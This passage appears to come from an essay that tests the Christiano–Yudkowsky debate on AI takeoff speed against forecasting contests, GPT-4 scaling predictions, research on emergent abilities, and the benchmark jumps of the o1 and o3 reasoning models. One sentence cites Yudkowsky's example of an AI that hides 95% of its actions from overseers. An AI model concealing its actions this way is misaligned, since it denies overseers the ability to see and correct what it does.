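At first, nearly all of the forecasting error on MATH came from one result. Google's Minerva model raised the best score from 7% to 50% on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. If the result had come out a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

MATH was too new to have a reliable earlier trend, but the forecasters' predictions can substitute for one. They expected AI to score 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. On a straight line between the last two figures, AI would have reached Minerva's score of 50.3% around the end of May 2025, so Minerva was about 2.9 years ahead of the forecast.

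Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, followed the contest for another year. By June 2023 a system built on GPT-4 had scored 69.6%, when the original forecast for that date was 21%. The gap can be split by year:

- **Gap in June 2022:** 50.3 − 12.7 = 37.6 points
- **Gap in June 2023:** 69.6 − 21 = 48.6 points
- **Added during the year:** 48.6 − 37.6 = 11 points

The MATH score took a large step with Minerva and then climbed faster than forecast. About 77% of the surprise in 2023 was already there when Minerva appeared. The other 23% built up because the score then rose by 19.3 points in a year instead of the expected 8.3. Measured in log-odds, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, Minerva's share is about 90%.

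The climb after Minerva had several ordinary causes. Steinhardt estimated that a larger and better-trained model should have added about 6 points, and he guessed that fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions added around 8. The contest rules also held the official score down. The same GPT-4 system could gain about 10 more points with a better method of choosing among its answers, but that method used training data the rules did not allow. In August 2023 another team reported 84.3% by letting GPT-4 run code, which the rules also excluded because the human comparison scores came from people without calculators.

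Minerva's jump on MATH is harder to interpret. The MATH paper reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and predicted that substantial progress would require better algorithms as well as larger models. Minerva scored far above that trend, which looks like the kind of break that Christiano had agreed would count in Yudkowsky's favor.

On the other hand, hardly anyone had tried to do well on MATH before. The forecasters seem to have had results only from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the GPT-3 result did not use step-by-step reasoning or a vote among many attempts. Several improvements that already existed, or soon would, could therefore raise the score all at once, much as years of gains in aircraft speed showed up together in the first non-stop Atlantic flight. There was a precedent in LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, where the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper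 to 49% within a year. Christiano's rule about crowded fields applies only loosely here, because few of the many people working on language models were working on MATH.

Still, Minerva is the clearest step in these forecasting records, and it should count somewhat in Yudkowsky's favour.

MMLU scores exceeded their forecast less dramatically. The best score in 2021 was 44%, and by June 2022 it had risen by 23.5 points, about 1.8 times as much as forecast. Steinhardt attributed the following year's gain, which came from GPT-4, mainly to larger scale. Yearly scores cannot rule out a sudden jump on MMLU, but steady progress at a faster rate than forecast would be enough to explain them.

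### After the first surprise

Some forecasters adjusted quickly. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did about as well or slightly better.

Hypermind's forecasters gave a range that included the MATH score this time, but they missed on MMLU again. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining two existing models would already score about 74.2% on MMLU, above their median forecast of 72.5%.

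The tournament's superforecasters also started with very low forecasts. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, only a few points above what Minerva scored at about the time those forecasts were due. They later raised their forecasts, but the experts' final ones still looked better. Steinhardt suspected that even the experts' ranges were too narrow.

By 2025, at least one group's forecasts were no longer consistently too low. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to predict the best benchmark scores at the end of the year. Most had some experience in AI, generally five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes.

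| Benchmark | Earlier score | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

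FrontierMath is close to a real version of benchmark B. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had just raised the best score from 2% to 24%, and the year-end forecast was still within one percentage point of the actual score. The match is imperfect because some respondents knew o3's score when they answered.

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, but this is only weak evidence that AI was slower than expected. Epoch found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model in its own tests, so the forecasters were in effect predicting that one system would solve more problems than all of those models combined.

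The respondents were much less accurate about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure in the survey explains part of the gap, but even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. The higher revenue slightly favours Christiano, since he expected AI to become very valuable well before it became overwhelming.

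### AI 2027 ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, overestimated the speed of progress in most of its numerical predictions. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding and then reaches superintelligence, both in 2027. In early 2026, the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and concluded that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

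The biggest benchmark miss was on SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, the best score rose 13 points by mid-2025, from 72% to 85%, but the actual score rose only 2.5 points, to 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than in the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

The overall grade depends heavily on the averaging method. Taking the predictions individually rather than by category gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The result for the length of coding tasks depends on which curve counts as the forecast. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central projection from the model behind the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group originally published, which contained an error.

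In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. But it had stopped counting the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, so the two grades cover different sets of predictions.

This kind of grade measures only speed. It compares how far the world and the scenario moved between two dates, so it would not show a jump between them. When the AI Futures Project first applied its 65% figure to the rest of the scenario, the takeoff moved from 2027 to a period between late 2027 and mid-2029. It started later and took longer, but the basic story stayed the same. The 2025 predictions also don't test the sudden part of the scenario, which was not due to happen yet.

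Some forecasts for 2026 were again too low. In January, Cotra, by then at METR, predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year. By early March, she wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that this forecast already seemed "clearly too conservative". *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey FRI ran between April and May, found that a panel of experts and superforecasters expected AI to have more impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

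### Whether repeated underestimation is evidence for jumps

If forecasts keep underestimating progress, the obvious correction is to predict a faster rate, which moves the predicted date of every milestone earlier. This is an argument for shorter timelines, and Christiano could accept it without changing his view of takeoff.

Where most progress comes in jumps, forecasters who get the average rate right should usually be a little too high and occasionally far too low. On benchmark B, for example, the forecaster was too high in 2022 and 2023 and too low in 2024. The MATH forecast fitted this pattern until the day it resolved, but most of the other misses do not clearly fit it. The MMLU, Cybench and OSWorld forecasts were too low, and finding out whether scores jumped would require checking the results between the two dates.

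The forecasters' narrow ranges are a better argument for Yudkowsky. In 2022, two of the four results Hypermind had forecast fell outside its 90% intervals. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the results independent, two or more misses would have happened only about 5% of the time. But the two misses, MATH and MMLU, both depended on progress in language models, so they were closer to one surprise than two. A range can also be too narrow because the forecaster was overconfident about how fast steady progress would be. Steinhardt's own ranges for the next year included the results on both benchmarks, though two successes are also weak evidence.

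The narrow ranges are a reason to be less confident in both continuous and discontinuous predictions. If experienced forecasters could not predict a benchmark score ten months ahead to within a factor of three, nobody should be very sure either that AI will pass through human level without a surprise or that it will jump.

Deferring to the best forecasters can't settle the matter either. FRI found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views about long-term risks, including the risk from AI.

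## Training experiments: GPT-4 and the question of emergent abilities

Unlike benchmark scores tracked over time, training experiments can test Christiano's prediction that AI performance would keep changing predictably with model size. Researchers train models of different sizes by the same method, then check whether the small models' results predict how well the large ones perform.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

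A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its *loss* measures its prediction error, which is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. *Scaling laws* describe how the loss falls as developers use more computing power, larger models or more data. The fall usually follows a power law, so multiplying the computing power by ten always reduces the loss by about the same percentage. If that percentage were 10%, a thousandfold increase would reduce the loss by 27%. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) mentions curves of this kind that span more than seven orders of magnitude.

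OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, describes a test of such a curve. OpenAI fitted the curve to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI used the curve to accurately predict the model's final loss on a body of code that was not in the training data.

Loss doesn't directly measure how useful a model is, so OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It found that the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work, followed a power law in training compute. It extrapolated this trend from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. On a logarithmic scale, an improvement from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%, so progress shows up even on problems that a small model nearly always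 fails.

The method doesn't work on problems that the small models never solve, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the graph for one group, where the prediction was very accurate. It said the predictions for the other five were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that this kind of forecast covers only tasks on which today's models already have some success. It therefore leaves out abilities that no small model shows at all, which are the ones that most worry people who expect jumps.

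These are still some of the best results for the continuity side, because OpenAI chose the measure and made the prediction before it knew the answer. But outsiders could not check them, because OpenAI disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor the computing power used to train it.

OpenAI also reported a result that no one would have predicted from smaller models. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model must say whether a bet was worth taking. For example, someone might pay $50 for a 10% chance of winning $100, and happen to win. The right answer is still no, because the chance was worth only $10 on average. Larger models had been doing worse on this task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. This kind of break would support Yudkowsky's view. However, the task came from a contest to find cases where larger models do worse, so it was already unusual, and the result is little evidence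 of how common such breaks are.

### The leap on professional exams

The exam results attracted far more attention. OpenAI gave the same exams to GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and estimated where each would rank among human candidates.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (for US lawyers) | 10th | 90th |
| LSAT (law-school admission) | 40th | 88th |
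| GRE quantitative (graduate admission) | 25th | 80th |
| GRE verbal | 63rd | 99th |
| GRE writing | 54th | 54th |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 10th–19th | 6th–12th |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | below 5th | below 5th |

The bar exam figure is probably too high. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that it matches GPT-4's rank among people who took the exam in Illinois in February, most of whom had failed it in July. The median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July, and GPT-4 scored 298. Martínez put GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile of July candidates, the 62nd of first-time takers, and the 48th of those who passed. On the essays alone, it ranked at about the 15th percentile of those who passed. The researchers who made the original estimate rejected this conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez still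 called the improvement over GPT-3.5 "clearly an impressive leap".

Percentiles also exaggerate gains in the middle of the human range, where most candidates are. If exam scores follow a bell curve and each new model improves on the last by 1.28 standard deviations, five successive models could rank at the 0.5th, 10th, 50th, 90th and 99.5th percentiles. The third and fourth models would look like breakthroughs even though progress was steady. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* reports bar exam scores of 50% for GPT-3.5, 75% for GPT-4 and 68% for the average person. GPT-4's 25-point gain over GPT-3.5 became a gain of 80 points when the results were expressed as percentiles.

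Two models are too few to show whether even the plain scores contain a step. MMLU, the set of multiple-choice exams in Steinhardt's forecasting contest, has a longer record. The best score rose by a little over two points a month between August 2021 and June 2022, when it reached 67.5%. At that rate, it would have reached about 86% by mid-March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI reported 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4. GPT-4's score was almost exactly on the earlier trend, though that trend is weak because it rests on only the August 2021 and June 2022 scores.

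### Abilities that only large models had

The debate about sudden abilities began before GPT-4. Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph of performance against size, the score stays near chance up to some threshold size and then rises well above chance.

The paper lists dozens of examples. GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers until it had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and it needed 175 billion to add four- or five-digit numbers. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did clearly better. Some techniques also worked only in large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, beat asking the question directly only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more.

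Both sides could cite one of these examples, the Word in Context test, in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single worked example, and its developers suspected that its basic design was the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without the design change they had suggested. Yudkowsky would expect the ability to arrive without warning, as it did, while Christiano would expect that it took only more scale.

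Some of the thresholds may be less sharp than they look. The largest PaLM used about ten times as much computing power as the next-largest, and performance may have improved gradually between the two. Thresholds also differ between model families. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

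### How a metric can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps. Suppose a correct answer consists of *L* tokens, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and the test gives no credit for a partly correct answer. Then:

**Chance of a fully correct answer = p^L**

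The table works this out for an answer of 20 tokens.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 67% |

If the four rows were models from successive years, the last would look like a jump. The share of fully correct answers rose by 11 points in the third year, and another rise of that size would have brought it to 23% in the fourth. The fourth model reaches 67%, which puts it (67 − 23) ÷ 11 = 4 years ahead of trend. On single-token accuracy, *p*, it is slightly behind trend, with a rise of 0.08 after earlier rises of 0.10 a year.

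A small test makes the jump look even sharper. The model in the first row gets about one answer in 1,250 fully right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test and appear to have no ability at all.

The formula assumes that errors in different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false, but their experiments roughly matched its predictions. They gave models from the GPT-3 family two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when an answer counted only if every digit was right, but it improved smoothly when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. With many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

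Multiple-choice tests can have the same effect, because a model gets no credit until it gives the correct option the highest probability. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified in BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, multiple choice and exact match. That figure is weaker evidence if most of the tests used those two rules. The group also produced a jump deliberately by taking image networks that were improving smoothly and counting only the pictures they reproduced to within a chosen margin of error.

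Schaeffer stated the conclusion more strongly in public than in the paper. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quotes him as saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper says that nothing in it should be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as small models got larger, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought the scoring rule was at best part of the explanation, because abilities also emerged on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to get wrong.

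The best evidence for real thresholds is Du, Zeng and colleagues' *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training on 12 sets of questions. Models of different sizes performed alike at the same loss. On eight sets, performance improved steadily from the beginning. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, a Chinese exam set called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in two languages.

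On MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This measure is continuous, but it also stayed flat until the same threshold. A second continuous measure, the Brier score, improved earlier. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to all the options, so lower is better. But they note that a better Brier score does not always mean better performance. On a question with four options, a model that gives 100% to a random option averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, even though neither picks the right answer more often than chance. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score, so part of that smoothness may reflect better-calibrated guessing.

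Du and colleagues found that performance climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, which is a change of slope rather than a step. No one could have predicted from the earlier scores alone when the climb would begin, but continued testing would have shown it as it happened.

Other experiments found abrupt differences even on continuous measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random starting point and found that they fell into separate clusters of better and worse runs. A sudden improvement from one model size to the next could therefore be partly luck. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked continuous measures inside the models and also reported discontinuous changes, though these models were much smaller than GPT-4.

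Many of the recorded jumps may also share a cause. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites research by Lu and colleagues, who attributed supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language, and learning from examples in the prompt. If they are right, the 137 abilities on Wei's list represent far fewer independent surprises. But one improvement could then produce many abilities at once, which is what Yudkowsky thought had happened in human evolution.

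The dispute is still open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) continues to describe the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

### Smooth causes and sudden consequences

The 20-token example supports Christiano's side on what causes jumps in scores, because a score can rise sharply without any sudden change inside the model. A developer who tracks accuracy on single tokens can also anticipate the rise.

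It supports Yudkowsky's side on the question of consequences. A sum with two wrong digits is wrong, and a program with two wrong tokens may not run. For someone who needs the whole answer, the ability appears as *p* rises from 0.90 to 0.98. Yudkowsky's example of an AI that can hide 95% of its actions is similar, because the other 5% can still expose it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan, assumes that general AI abilities will not make large jumps as investment grows gradually, but it doubts that smooth alternative metrics support this assumption. What people can do with a model depends on the all-or-nothing score, and it is unclear whether a smooth metric can predict that score. Researchers may also be choosing the smooth metric only after they have seen a sudden improvement. The last objection does not apply to OpenAI's HumanEval forecast,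 because OpenAI chose its metric in advance.

However, some output is useful even when it is partly wrong. A programmer can often repair a line with two wrong tokens, so a coding assistant can be useful long before it can work alone. Usefulness should rise gradually when people check and correct the output, as Christiano expected, but is more likely to arrive suddenly when an AI works unsupervised.

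### Predicting scores since GPT-4

OpenAI's success in predicting HumanEval results may not extend to most other tests. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, as models grew, performance got worse, went up and down, showed no clear trend, or improved suddenly.

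Performance on most of these tasks was hard to predict, but noisy scores are not evidence of a sudden jump. Some of the irregularity also came from the experiments themselves. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, went up and down with scale in one study and followed a clean curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer options. On another test, the trend disappeared only because the models were too similar. The models in one of the two studies had at most a billion parameters, so these results may not carry over to frontier systems.

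Newer methods predict scores more accurately. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict scores from a model's earlier results and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) improved predictions for two Llama 2 models by also accounting for prompt length.

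A low average error can hide the events that matter in the takeoff dispute. If a method missed by 40 points on three of 66 tasks and was exactly right on the others, its average error would be only 1.8 points. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) similarly summarizes earlier research as showing that accuracy often follows a simple power law in controlled experiments, but that real models frequently depart from it.

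### Which predictions GPT-4 tested

GPT-4 is good evidence for Christiano's claim that performance would keep following model size. Its loss stayed on trend over a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power, and so did its results on most of a coding test over a thousandfold increase. This does little to weaken Yudkowsky's position, since he had been willing to extend existing trends.

GPT-4 was also consistent with Yudkowsky's view that scaling would not produce general intelligence without another big insight. It did well on law exams but ranked near the bottom in programming contests, so it was not generally as capable as people. But its weaknesses don't show that an insight was missing, because a larger model might have overcome them.

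The exams give only a first indication of how fast AI moves through the human range. On the bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored near the bottom of human candidates and GPT-4 scored at least in the middle, while their GRE writing scores were the same. Two models are too few to test Christiano's prediction, which was about many tasks over several years.

OpenAI's forecasts also assumed that the training method would stay the same. OpenAI could use them to predict where GPT-4 would fall on an existing curve, but not how far a new method might shift that curve. Yudkowsky expected more large shifts of this kind than Christiano did.

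## Benchmark scores before and after the first reasoning models

OpenAI introduced a new method of this kind on 12 September 2024, eighteen months after GPT-4, when it announced o1, the first widely known *reasoning model*. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI previewed a stronger successor, o3, on 20 December and released a version of it in April 2025. Scores on several hard tests rose so much in those seven months that o1 and o3 are the strongest candidates for a step between 2023 and 2025.

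### Training a model to think for longer

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one wasn't working. OpenAI published few details of the training.

The method gave developers a second way to improve answers. Besides using more computation in training, they could use more *test-time compute*, the computation a model uses while answering, by letting it think for longer or by taking many attempts and choosing among them. OpenAI tested o1 on the AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, and its accuracy rose smoothly with the logarithm of both training and test-time compute. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74%. A vote among 64 attempts gave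 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function gave 93%.

A version of o1 with extra training in programming gained even more from repeated attempts. Under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem, it ranked in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored above the gold-medal threshold. From o1 onwards, a benchmark score means little unless the reader knows how much computation the model used for each answer.

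### The scores

| Test | Before o1 | o1 | o3 preview (December 2024) | Who tested o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% (GPT-4o) | 74.4% | 96.7% | OpenAI |
| Codeforces rating | 808 (GPT-4o) | 1,673 | 2,727 | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o) | up to 32% | 75.7%; 87.5% with 172 times the compute | ARC Prize |
| FrontierMath | under 2% (GPT-4, Gemini) | – | just over 25% | OpenAI |

The AIME figures may not be comparable, because o3's 96.7% may come from a vote among multiple attempts. A chart from the o3 launch, recorded in Willison's *Live blog* (2024), showed o1 at 83.3%, which was its September score for a vote among 64 attempts. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, o3's rating came from a vote among an undisclosed number of attempts, according to Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3*.

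Codeforces ratings have no maximum, which makes the size of a step easier to measure. OpenAI had given GPT-4 a rating of 392 in March 2023. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, rated 808, so the old trend was about 357 points a year. By September it predicted 927, and o1 reached 1,673:

**(1,673 − 927) ÷ 357 = 2.1 years ahead of trend**

By the same calculation, o3 was 4.8 years ahead of the trend in December. Both figures are rough, because the trend is based on two models and OpenAI did not test all four models in the same way.

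### ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles. Each shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested o3 on 100 puzzles it had kept off the internet. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called the result a "step-function increase in AI capabilities".

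GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024, a gain of 1.25 percentage points a year. The cheaper o3 run was 56 years ahead of that linear trend. But a model can improve a lot while its score stays near zero, so a trend in log-odds is a fairer comparison. The log-odds of zero are undefined, but if GPT-3 would have solved between 0.1% and 0.5% of the puzzles, the same o3 run was between 3.5 and 6.3 years ahead of the log-odds trend.

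However, OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no untrained version to compare it with. The cheaper run used 6 attempts per puzzle and the more expensive one used 1,024. ARC Prize has revised its cost estimates several times, depending on the price per token it assumed. Its estimates for the cheaper run include $200 and $26 a puzzle. For the more expensive run, BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that the estimate had risen from about $3,000 to possibly $30,000 a puzzle, and ARC Prize's later figure is $4,560. People solved the same kind of puzzle for about $5.

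The model OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different one. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it was not trained directly on the puzzles and that it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. By June, ARC Prize had measured 60.8% at the high setting, for $0.50 a puzzle. Even the 53% score was 2 to 4 years ahead of trend, under the same assumptions about GPT-3.

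The o3 result was a jump only among general-purpose language models, and it barely moved the frontier if that includes every AI system. By the end of 2024, a combination of small programs from the ARC Prize contest could score 81% on another private set of puzzles, and brute-force search had reached up to 50% years earlier.

### Two FrontierMath scores for o3

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished problems written by mathematicians. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models scored below 2% and that o3 scored "a shade over 25%" in OpenAI's demonstration. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the released model scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025.

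Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used more test-time compute or a better scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and organise its work. OpenAI also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. Glazer, who worked on FrontierMath, pointed out that OpenAI's announcement had included two scores, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. He was fairly sure that the public could not access the higher level of performance. There was a similar gap for the smaller o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch measured 11%.

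OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* concedes that Epoch AI had not explained this relationship clearly enough. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But OpenAI itself measured the jump from 2% to 24% that the AI Digest's forecasters started from, and the jump was only about a third as large on Epoch's test.

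### What the gain was worth in computing power

Scores on different tests are hard to combine, so Epoch AI converted the improvement into training compute. It took the GPT models that had no reasoning training and fitted an S-shaped curve of score against *pre-training* compute, the compute spent on learning to predict text. It then found the point where this curve reached o1's score:

**Compute-equivalent gain = pre-training compute the old method would have needed to match o1 ÷ compute used for GPT-4o**

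The estimated gain was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, and roughly 10 across GPQA Diamond and two sets of contest mathematics problems. Epoch repeated the calculation for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the newer model was the older one with reasoning training. Those gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 17 to 20 months:

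**log 10 ÷ log 5 = 1.43 years; log 10 ÷ log 4 = 1.66 years**

o1 came only four months after GPT-4o, so a tenfold gain put it 13 to 16 months ahead of the trend in compute. Algorithms were also improving. If their efficiency tripled each year, the rate Scott Alexander gave in his retrospective on Cotra's forecast, compute and algorithms together would have produced a tenfold gain in 10 or 11 months, and o1 was only 6 or 7 months ahead. A hundredfold gain, at the top of Epoch's range, would put o1 about two and a half to three years ahead on compute alone.

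These leads are much smaller than those on Codeforces and ARC-AGI-1, and very uncertain. Epoch had few models to fit, and it ignored other algorithmic progress, which may have made its estimate too low. Some of the gain also came from using more compute on each answer. In the Claude models, reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, which would be roughly a threefold gain each. The longer thinking made answers 10 to 20 times as long.

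The method also assumes that more pre-training would eventually have matched o1. ARC Prize disagreed about its own puzzles: "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." Language models had grown enormously between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, but their scores on the puzzles had risen only five points.

### Evidence for and against a step

Some of the best evidence for a sudden jump comes from Blocksworld, a test in which a model must plan a sequence of moves to rearrange stacked blocks. An obfuscated version disguises the names of the objects and actions so that the model cannot rely on familiar wording. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* cites tests by Valmeekam and colleagues in which earlier language models solved at most 4.3% of the obfuscated problems, while o1-preview, the early version of o1, solved 52.8%. But on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the same article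 reports that o1-preview scored 21.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 21% without reasoning training.

The ideas behind o1 were not new. *Primers • OpenAI o1* lists several earlier papers, including *Let's Verify Step by Step* and *STaR*, which is about models that learn from their own successful reasoning. Rute remarked on launch day that the approach closely resembled what already worked for proving theorems by computer, in the chat thread *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024). Someone who had followed this research could have predicted a model like o1, but that does not make the step any smaller, just as Grace's missile was still a jump in speed even though it could have been forecast.

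The gains were also uneven. Epoch found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks it checked and gains of more than five percentage points on most of the rest. Reasoning models barely improved at creative writing or at working out where a photograph was taken. Epoch suspects that they improved most at mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, which gives reinforcement learning a clear signal. Benchmarks tend to have checkable answers too, so they probably make the improvement look broader than it was.

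Other developers soon built similar models. When OpenAI previewed o3, Willison could already list some from Alibaba's Qwen team, DeepSeek and Google. Six months later, *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* from ARC Prize reported ARC-AGI-1 scores of 40% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 33% for two Gemini models. Quick imitation limits how much power one company gains from a step. It also suggests that several laboratories were close to the same idea, but it doesn't change how far the best score rose.

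On balance, o1 and o3 were a step forward on problems with checkable answers, probably equal to about a year of progress, and to several years on a few tests.

### Harder tests, to September 2026

After o3, benchmark designers released tests on which the new models again scored close to zero. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format, and the released o3 scored under 3% at its low and medium settings. Claude Opus 4 had the best score in ARC Prize's June table, at 8.6%. In December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 54%. Some of the rise may reflect familiarity with this style of puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argued that reasoning performance still depended on how much relevant knowledge a model had, and that this dependence had created new forms of contamination.

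ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with unfamiliar games and measures how efficiently a system learns to play them. Epoch added FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025. Both tests have scores from two sets of conditions, which the table lists separately.

| Test and conditions | Leading scores |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.43% (GPT-5.5, May 2026); 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol); 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July); 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
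| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
| Tier 4, original problems | about 5% (July 2025); 13% (GPT-5 Pro); 19% (Gemini 3 Pro); 31% (GPT-5.2 Pro, January 2026); 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
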